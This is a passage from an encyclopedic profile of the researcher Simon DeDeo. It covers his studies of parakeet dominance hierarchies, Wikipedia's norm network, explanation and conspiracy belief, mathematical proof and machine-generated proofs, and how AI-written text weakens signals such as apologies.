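A hierarchy can also form without such knowledge. *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors* showed in simulations that hierarchies closely resembling natural ones form when each contest changes only the state of the two contestants. This mechanism explains the existence of ranks more easily than it explains the parakeets' change of targets after a week. Cliques are not an obvious alternative explanation either, since *The interplay between ranking and communities in networks* found no meaningful communities in the first group's attacks.

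Hobson's laboratory has since run experiments in which it removed parakeets from captive groups and later returned them (van der Marel, Francis and colleagues, 2026, *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*). An earlier analysis of the same experiments found that none of the returning birds regained its old rank. This suggests that rank depends more on recent events than on a bird's own qualities, which fits the feedback loop. The preference for attacking close rivals turned out to be less general, appearing in only 17 of 77 three-day periods. In the others, the birds attacked anyone ranked below them or targeted those far below.

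Wikipedia's rules have a hierarchy. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016) started at the page "Assume good faith" and followed links until they had 1,976 pages on how editors should behave, with 17,235 links between them. They scored each page by how often someone clicking links at random would land on it, as Google's original PageRank algorithm did for web pages.

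Most of the 20 highest-scoring pages in 2015 dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3 per cent of its peak number of active editors. Scores in 2001 and 2015 had a correlation of 0.87. As editors wrote more pages, the areas around the main norms grew further apart, and pages close together in the network became more alike in content. Heaberlin and DeDeo thought this resembled older bureaucracies, which invoke grand principles, such as neutrality, that drift away from each other and from daily practice. DeDeo's press list at the Santa Fe Institute includes Gizmodo's coverage of the study, "Wikipedia Is Basically a Corporate Bureaucracy".

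Links show which rules editors cite when they write about rules, but not which ones they obey. A page can also remain central in the network while people rewrite its text. Heaberlin and DeDeo acknowledge that they do not know how individual editors understand or use the network.

### Two theories of how societies begin

DeDeo drew on the parakeets and Wikipedia in a book chapter, *Major Transitions in Political Order* (2015). The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had argued that major transitions in evolution came from new ways of storing and transmitting information. DeDeo extended the idea to societies, where he thinks the transitions came from new ways of processing information. Nobody can track everything that everyone does, so individuals act on coarse-grained summaries. Their actions change the society that the summaries describe.

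He proposes three transitions. In the first, animals learn group-level facts such as rank and use them to their own advantage. Macaques, for example, silently bare their teeth to signal submission, which can prevent a fight. In the second, individuals begin to act on norms, or shared ideas of how things ought to be. His evidence comes from Wikipedia, where the chance of a revert falls during long cooperative runs. He found that a simple game could explain the fall if editors wanted cooperation more as they saw more of it. In the third, norms join into mutually supporting bundles. For example, Wikipedia's page on assuming good faith links to an essay against labelling others as rule-breakers, which links to the rules on civility and neutrality.

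The first transition has the best support. Hobson and DeDeo saw order appear where there had been none, and the later removals give some experimental backing to the idea that the group produces rank.

The case for the second is weaker, because editors who expected punishment would behave the same way as editors whose wishes had changed. DeDeo acknowledges this and calls it a limitation of utility theory, which puts every motive on a single scale. And if the revert pattern only reflects drift in a page's level of conflict, no norm is needed to explain it.

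For the third, the norm network shows that rules cluster on the page, but not that they cluster in people's minds. DeDeo also cites the Old Bailey, where words about medical evidence and drunkenness began to distinguish violent trials later than words about death did. He reads this as several norms changing together. But a growing medical profession could have led more doctors to testify even if norms weren't changing together.

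None of these studies observed a society passing from one stage to the next. The parakeets took a week to learn their ranks, but they already had the ability to learn them. The French Assembly developed a new way of handling information within two years, but its members had arrived with norms and norm bundles. DeDeo leaves open whether other animals have norm bundles and whether bundling began gradually or suddenly.

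In *Origin Gaps and the Eternal Sunshine of the Second-Order Pendulum*, an essay that won a prize from the Foundational Questions Institute, DeDeo (2017) returns to physics and asks why physicists can predict the formation of stars but not the existence of people who study them. His answer is self-reference. Once a system can represent and act on itself, some questions about what it will do have no general answer, much as no computer program can find the shortest description of every number. He suggests that life, minds and societies all began when a system gained a new ability to represent and act on itself.

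Self-reference needs memory, and the basic laws of physics have none in the relevant sense. They relate forces to acceleration, the second derivative of position, and laws with higher derivatives bring the instabilities that DeDeo, Psaltis and Cooney had tried to cure in their work on gravity. Yet a person in a lift feels jerk, the third derivative, because the brain stores one sensation of acceleration and compares it with the next. Coarse-graining, which averages over small details, can similarly produce approximate laws that contain higher derivatives. If these laws are unstable, the only consequence is that the approximation sometimes fails. DeDeo concludes that averaging may have been the first source of memory in the universe.

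The essay's claim is about what nobody could have predicted beforehand, and the empirical studies do not test it. They find regularities in societies that already exist, which is consistent with the essay. DeDeo himself raises the mathematical objection that impossibility theorems of this sort usually require something infinite, while the Earth is finite, so in principle one could list every possible outcome. He replies that a list is not the kind of rule or insight that scientists want. He also accepts that the memories in cells, brains and written records are far more complex than anything a physicist's averaging produces, and he does not try to derive them from it.

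## Carnegie Mellon: explanation, mathematical proof and AI, from 2017

DeDeo joined Carnegie Mellon's Department of Social and Decision Sciences as an assistant professor in January 2017. Ritchie (2017), in *Complex Social Systems Expert Joins Social and Decision Sciences Department*, reported that his courses would include "Bubbles, Norms and Revolutions". He became an associate professor in 2021 and still held that title in November 2023, when the university named him a core member of its new Institute for Complex Social Dynamics. The university's *People* page now lists him as a professor, so he was promoted after that. Some older profiles elsewhere still list him as an assistant professor.

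Between 2017 and about 2022, DeDeo raised $944,757 from outside the university, according to his CV. The largest award was $350,698 from the US Army Research Office, for work on the role of information in conflict. Principal Financial, an insurance and investment company, gave the Laboratory for Social Minds $150,000, and two Templeton charities gave $90,000 for studies of cultural evolution and scientific creativity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term future, gave $31,000 for his "Better Explanations Project", which in practice was general support for the lab.

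A later grant from the John Templeton Foundation, number 63750, supports the Proofs and Reasons Project, DeDeo wrote in the abstract for *Alien Proofs*, a talk he gave in Pittsburgh in April 2026. The grant is titled "Explaining Universal Truths". The foundation describes a Carnegie Mellon project on the same subject without naming DeDeo. The project's three postdoctoral fellows study how mathematicians find and explain proofs, how the limits of computation affect them, and how AI may change what they pay attention to.

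### What makes an explanation good

DeDeo told Phys.org in January 2021 that people often agree on the facts but disagree on the explanations. He had been studying such disagreements with Zachary Wojtowicz, then a doctoral student in his department and later a researcher at Harvard. Their paper *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) connects Bayes's rule to explanatory values, which are features such as simplicity and breadth that make one explanation seem better than another.

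Bayes's rule multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability that the theory gives to the data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the part that concerns the data then splits in two. For a theory $t$ and facts $d_1, \dots, d_n$,

$$\log P(t\,|\,d) = \log P(t) + \sum_{i}\log P(d_i\,|\,t) + \log\frac{P(d_1,\dots,d_n\,|\,t)}{\prod_i P(d_i\,|\,t)} - \log P(d).$$

The prior, $P(t)$, favours simplicity if simpler theories start out more probable. The sum measures how well the theory predicts each fact on its own. The fraction measures how well the theory connects the facts, and it is large when the theory predicts that they occur together more often than they would by chance. $P(d)$ is the same for every theory, so it cannot affect the choice between theories.

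Suppose a minister cancels a speech on the day the ministry's website fails, and each event happens on one day in 100. If they are unrelated, both will happen on one day in 10,000. If a plot always causes them together, both will happen on one day in 100. Each event alone is equally probable under either explanation, but the pair is 100 times more probable under the plot. If the plot was 100,000 times less probable than coincidence to begin with, it is still 1,000 times less probable after both events. Someone who gives this factor of 100 three times its proper weight, in effect counting it three times, multiplies the plot's odds by a million instead and ends up favouring it by 10 to 1.

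A preference for explanations that connect facts could therefore make conspiracy theories attractive to people who have the same facts as everyone else. In January 2021 a Bloomberg Opinion column on the appeal of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, covered this research. A person who weighs everything correctly but thinks plots are common will also reach the same conclusion, so the belief alone isn't enough to identify the cause. An experiment could separate the two causes by changing how well the facts fit together while keeping the plausibility of a plot fixed.

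### How a long proof can convince

Each step in a mathematical proof is meant to follow logically from earlier ones, which seems to leave no room for such differences of taste. But people make mistakes in logic. If a proof needs all of its 100 steps and each is 99 per cent reliable, the proof has only about a 37 per cent chance of being sound. Even with one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than 700 steps probably contains a mistake. Yet mathematicians are almost certain of many longer proofs.

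In *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020, published in the journal Cognition in 2022), Scott Viteri and DeDeo traced this confidence to the structure of proofs. Viteri was a fellow in DeDeo's lab before starting a doctorate in computer science at Stanford. The two analysed 48 proofs written in Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step, and five that they mapped by hand, including examples from Euclid and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They represented each proof as a network, with a node for every claim and a link from each claim to those it depends on.

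A simulated reader then went through the network, marking claims as true or false. She starts with a slight bias towards believing the proof and considers each claim about ten times. If changing her verdict would bring a claim into line with most of its neighbours, she changes it. Otherwise she changes it with probability

$$\frac{e^{-2\beta D}}{1+e^{-2\beta D}},$$

where $D$ is the number of neighbours that agree with her present verdict minus the number that would agree with the opposite one, and $\beta$ is her trust in the links. When a claim agrees with three of its four neighbours, $D = 2$. A reader with $\beta = 0.25$ will then change her mind 27 per cent of the time, and one with $\beta = 1$ only 2 per cent of the time.

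A claim's neighbours include the claims that rely on it, so belief can spread backwards from a conclusion to its premises. Philosophers call this abduction. For example, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell proved from logical axioms that 1 + 1 = 2, and the proof does more to reassure readers about the axioms than about arithmetic.

A path through a proof gets weaker as it gets longer, but the number of paths between two claims can grow fast enough to offset this. Confidence then spreads across the network of claims. Viteri and DeDeo found that belief could jump from uncertainty to near-certainty at reasonable error rates. This jump may not happen if the reader trusts deduction much more than abduction, or the reverse.

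This explains how a reader might become confident in a proof, but not whether the reader is right. A flawed proof of something everyone believes can benefit from the same backward support. Viteri and DeDeo mention long-standing gaps in proofs about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, as a case where intuition hid mistakes. Several paths also offer little protection if they share an error. The study simulated readers on real networks and did not measure how any mathematician's confidence changed while reading.

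### Reasons why a necessary truth is true

Someone can be certain that a theorem is true and still want to know why. Explanations usually mention something that could have been different, such as how hard you studied for an exam, but nothing in mathematics could have been different once the axioms are fixed. In *Explaining Necessary Truths* (2025), DeDeo and Gülce Kardeş, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado and the Santa Fe Institute, proposed that people draw their explanations from the process of searching for the answer.

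Kardeş and DeDeo used satisfiability (SAT) puzzles, in which you must decide which variables are true so that every clause in a list holds. One of their puzzles has four variables and includes the clauses "$x_3$ or $x_4$" and "$x_3$ or not $x_4$". Whatever $x_4$ is, $x_3$ has to be true, and the other values follow from that. This makes $x_3$ the natural reason to give for the solution, although a valid deduction could begin with any of the four variables. Someone who started by guessing that $x_4$ was true would eventually reach a contradiction and have to go back, and might then say the solution holds because $x_4$ is false. They call this a "fictitious contingency", because only the search could have gone differently.

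They tested the idea on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in place of human subjects. Each puzzle had four variables, four to six clauses and exactly one solution. The model solved about 32,000 versions and named one variable as the main reason for each answer. Random choice would name each variable 25 per cent of the time.

| Variable | Cited when available | Cited when no other reason competed |
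|---|---|---|
| Fixed outright by a one-variable clause | 52% | 68% |
| Fixed by a pair of clauses, like $x_3$ above | 35% | 50% |
| Guessed wrongly, then corrected | 36% | 38% |

The odds of being named were also about four times as high for a variable that appeared in more clauses than any other. The model's wording varied with the kind of reason. It used causal words such as "forces" mainly for one-variable clauses. It rarely used words such as "otherwise" and "would", and did so mainly after a corrected mistake.

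This shows that the theory makes predictions an experiment could contradict, but Kardeş and DeDeo say it is not evidence about people. The result for mistakes is the least secure, because the prompt told the model to keep track of its false assumptions and report one at the end. A person without that instruction might forget the mistake and remember only the shortcut.

### Truths without good reasons

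Some truths may have no satisfying explanation. In *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements* (2023), the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. He therefore thinks we should believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to $4 \times 10^{18}$, and the primes behave statistically as if it were true, so a counterexample would be an outrageous coincidence with no apparent reason.

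In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) points out that a counterexample would have a proof. If a number $n$ with a thousand digits broke the rule, you could list every prime $p$ below $n$ and show that $n - p$ is never prime. The list would have around $10^{996}$ entries, and although it would establish the fact, nobody would call it a good reason. DeDeo therefore weakens Gowers's principle to say that a coincidence in mathematics has a reasonably short proof.

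Even the weaker version is surprising in light of complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require. Most researchers believe that NP ≠ coNP, which implies that no proof system gives every logical truth a proof that is both short and easy to check. If they are right, the number of truths without such proofs grows exponentially with the length of the statement, and adding axioms will not eliminate them. There is also reason to think that no efficient method can identify them in advance. DeDeo asks how mathematicians keep finding truths with manageable proofs.

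Perhaps there can be good reasons to believe a claim that has no short proof. DeDeo's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of the primes. It has so many useful consequences that they seem like a reason to believe it. The example is now dated, because mathematicians proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026. Alternatively, Gowers's principle may be false but useful, because it keeps mathematicians from wasting years on truths that hold for no good reason. DeDeo finds more promise in the idea that mathematicians adjust their definitions until interesting facts become provable. On this view, mathematics is a habitable region that people have made within a much larger and mostly hostile territory.

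The puzzle depends on whether mathematicians should expect to meet hard truths. DeDeo concedes that the easiest ones to write down are arbitrary statements with no obvious use, and that we learn little from their abundance about the questions mathematicians ask. But if some hard truths are useful, computers might establish them by brute force, and people could build new fields on these "alien lemmas" without understanding why they hold. He doubts this would be easy, because such proofs lack the structure that makes compression possible and would offer no clue about what to try next.

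Neither this argument nor the one about SAT puzzles relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that SAT puzzles with three variables per clause take exponential time to solve in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also posted its own refutation. A record of the steps in the faster method for solving these puzzles can serve as a proof, so DeDeo's hard truths have proofs of less than exponential length. If NP ≠ coNP, some proofs must still grow faster than any polynomial, which is all his argument requires.

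### Proofs by machine

DeDeo's essay *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2024) takes its title from an imaginary AI mathematician that the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, of the Institute for Advanced Study, proposed as a thought experiment. DeDeo considers how such a machine would affect mathematicians' experience of their subject, including the chance to hunt for "glitches", or uncanny consequences of their own definitions.

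An early attempt to verify a theorem about prime numbers by computer used a mistaken definition, under which there were no primes. The computer accepted the proof because any statement about all the members of an empty set is true. DeDeo and Eamon Duede, a philosopher at Purdue University, discuss this case in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026). They use it to question the common view that an ordinary written proof is correct if it corresponds to a fully formal version that a machine could check.

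A formal proof supports a written one only if the two correspond, meaning that they state the same theorem and follow the same steps. A computer can verify that there is no largest prime, for example, but a written argument for this theorem can still be wrong. One faulty argument starts by assuming that $N$ is the largest prime. Multiplying all the numbers up to $N$ and adding one gives a result that is not divisible by any number from 2 to $N$. This result is then wrongly taken to be prime, which contradicts the assumption. For $N = 5$, the result is 121, or 11 × 11. DeDeo and Duede argue that people have to gather evidence of both the same theorem and the same steps, which they can do by comparing the structures of the two proofs, checking whether one led to the other, or seeing whether each helps to explain the other.

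AI can weaken the last two kinds of evidence. A human team had been building a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions when, in February 2026, AI tools from the company Math, Inc. unexpectedly completed it. The logician Jeremy Avigad called the formalization close to worthless "on its own", because nobody had doubted the theorem. The team had wanted to understand the result better and build tools for later work. DeDeo and Duede's argument is also relevant to the study with Viteri, which used Coq networks as a guide to how people come to believe proofs. The steps of a formal proof may be connected quite differently from those in the version a mathematician reads, so the five hand-mapped proofs are important evidence despite their small number.

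DeDeo and Zhengqin Fan, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, built Meno, a system that proves the same theorem repeatedly, to see how machine proofs differ from human ones (Fan and DeDeo 2026, *Ablation and the Meno*). Meno, named after Plato's dialogue, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. It drafts an informal proof, breaks it into steps and writes each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, going back when it gets stuck. In some runs, the researchers withheld the tools that let Meno prove that something exists without constructing it, which they call ablation.

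Meno produced 183 proofs of three theorems from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, for 50 cents to $3 each. Fan and DeDeo fed each proof to another language model and recorded its internal state at the end as a list of 5,140 numbers, so that similar proofs should get similar lists. The proofs varied in only a few ways. A flat map preserved most of the distances between them, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.97, and they often fell along curves or in simple clusters. Tao's own Lean proofs were far from all of them. Withholding the tools made little difference, partly because many of the proofs Meno found naturally did not need them.

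The distance between the machine proofs and Tao's is intriguing, but the comparison includes only one human proof of each theorem. All the machine proofs came from the same procedure and the same family of models, so some of the gap could be a difference in coding style. Lean proofs of these theorems by a few dozen people would show whether Tao's are typical of human proofs.

### When thinking becomes cheap

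DeDeo's list of talks and press at the Santa Fe Institute includes a joint submission from the Alan Turing Institute to the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence, dated 6 September 2017, in his first year at Carnegie Mellon. The submission covers the nature, ethics and political future of AI. His later work with Wojtowicz is narrower and examines how AI affects trust between people who have little reason to trust each other.

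In *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), Wojtowicz and DeDeo define a mental proof as an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about the performer's mind. If you have wronged a friend, saying that you care proves little, because you would say so whether or not it was true. A good apology is better evidence, in two ways.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that an apology needs to be both a costly signal and a proof of knowledge. It is a costly signal because thinking through what happened takes time and attention, which someone who didn't value the friendship would be less willing to spend. A proof of knowledge, an idea from cryptography, shows that you know something by doing what would be very hard without that knowledge. An apology that describes exactly how you hurt your friend shows that you understand what to avoid next time. A heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so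 does an accurate one that seems to have taken no effort.

A language model can supply the detail and save the writer the effort, so the friend learns little from the text about whether the writer provided either. Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher found in experiments that people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, if the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI to correct spelling and grammar did not have these effects. A general dislike of AI is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the results fit the idea that people care about the thought behind the words.

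A signal can survive when AI makes thinking easier. Suppose a convincing apology takes 4 units of effort for a thoughtful person and 14 for a careless one, and forgiveness is worth 10 to each. Only the thoughtful person will apologise. If AI removes the effort for both, anyone can apologise and the signal is gone. If AI halves the effort, to 2 and 7, a difference remains, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that the apology can keep some of its force. But with forgiveness still worth 10, the careless person will now apologise too, so the signal works only when the reward is between 2 and 7.

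The same reasoning applies to job applications, online communities and political movements. Someone who meets many people arguing for an unusual belief may take their effort as a sign that the belief is widespread. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect people to discount even sincere arguments once everyone knows that machines can produce similar ones without effort. They expect the people harmed most to be those with no institution to vouch for them, such as a student in a country without a reliable system of qualifications, whose thoughtful email to a professor might once have led to a reply. Clear labels for AI-written text would help if people could trust them.

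Losing some of these signals may do little harm. Economists have long known that signalling can be wasteful, as when people spend years on a degree mainly to show that they could finish it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that AI could improve matters in such cases, depending on what replaces the signal, but they do not specify which cases those are.
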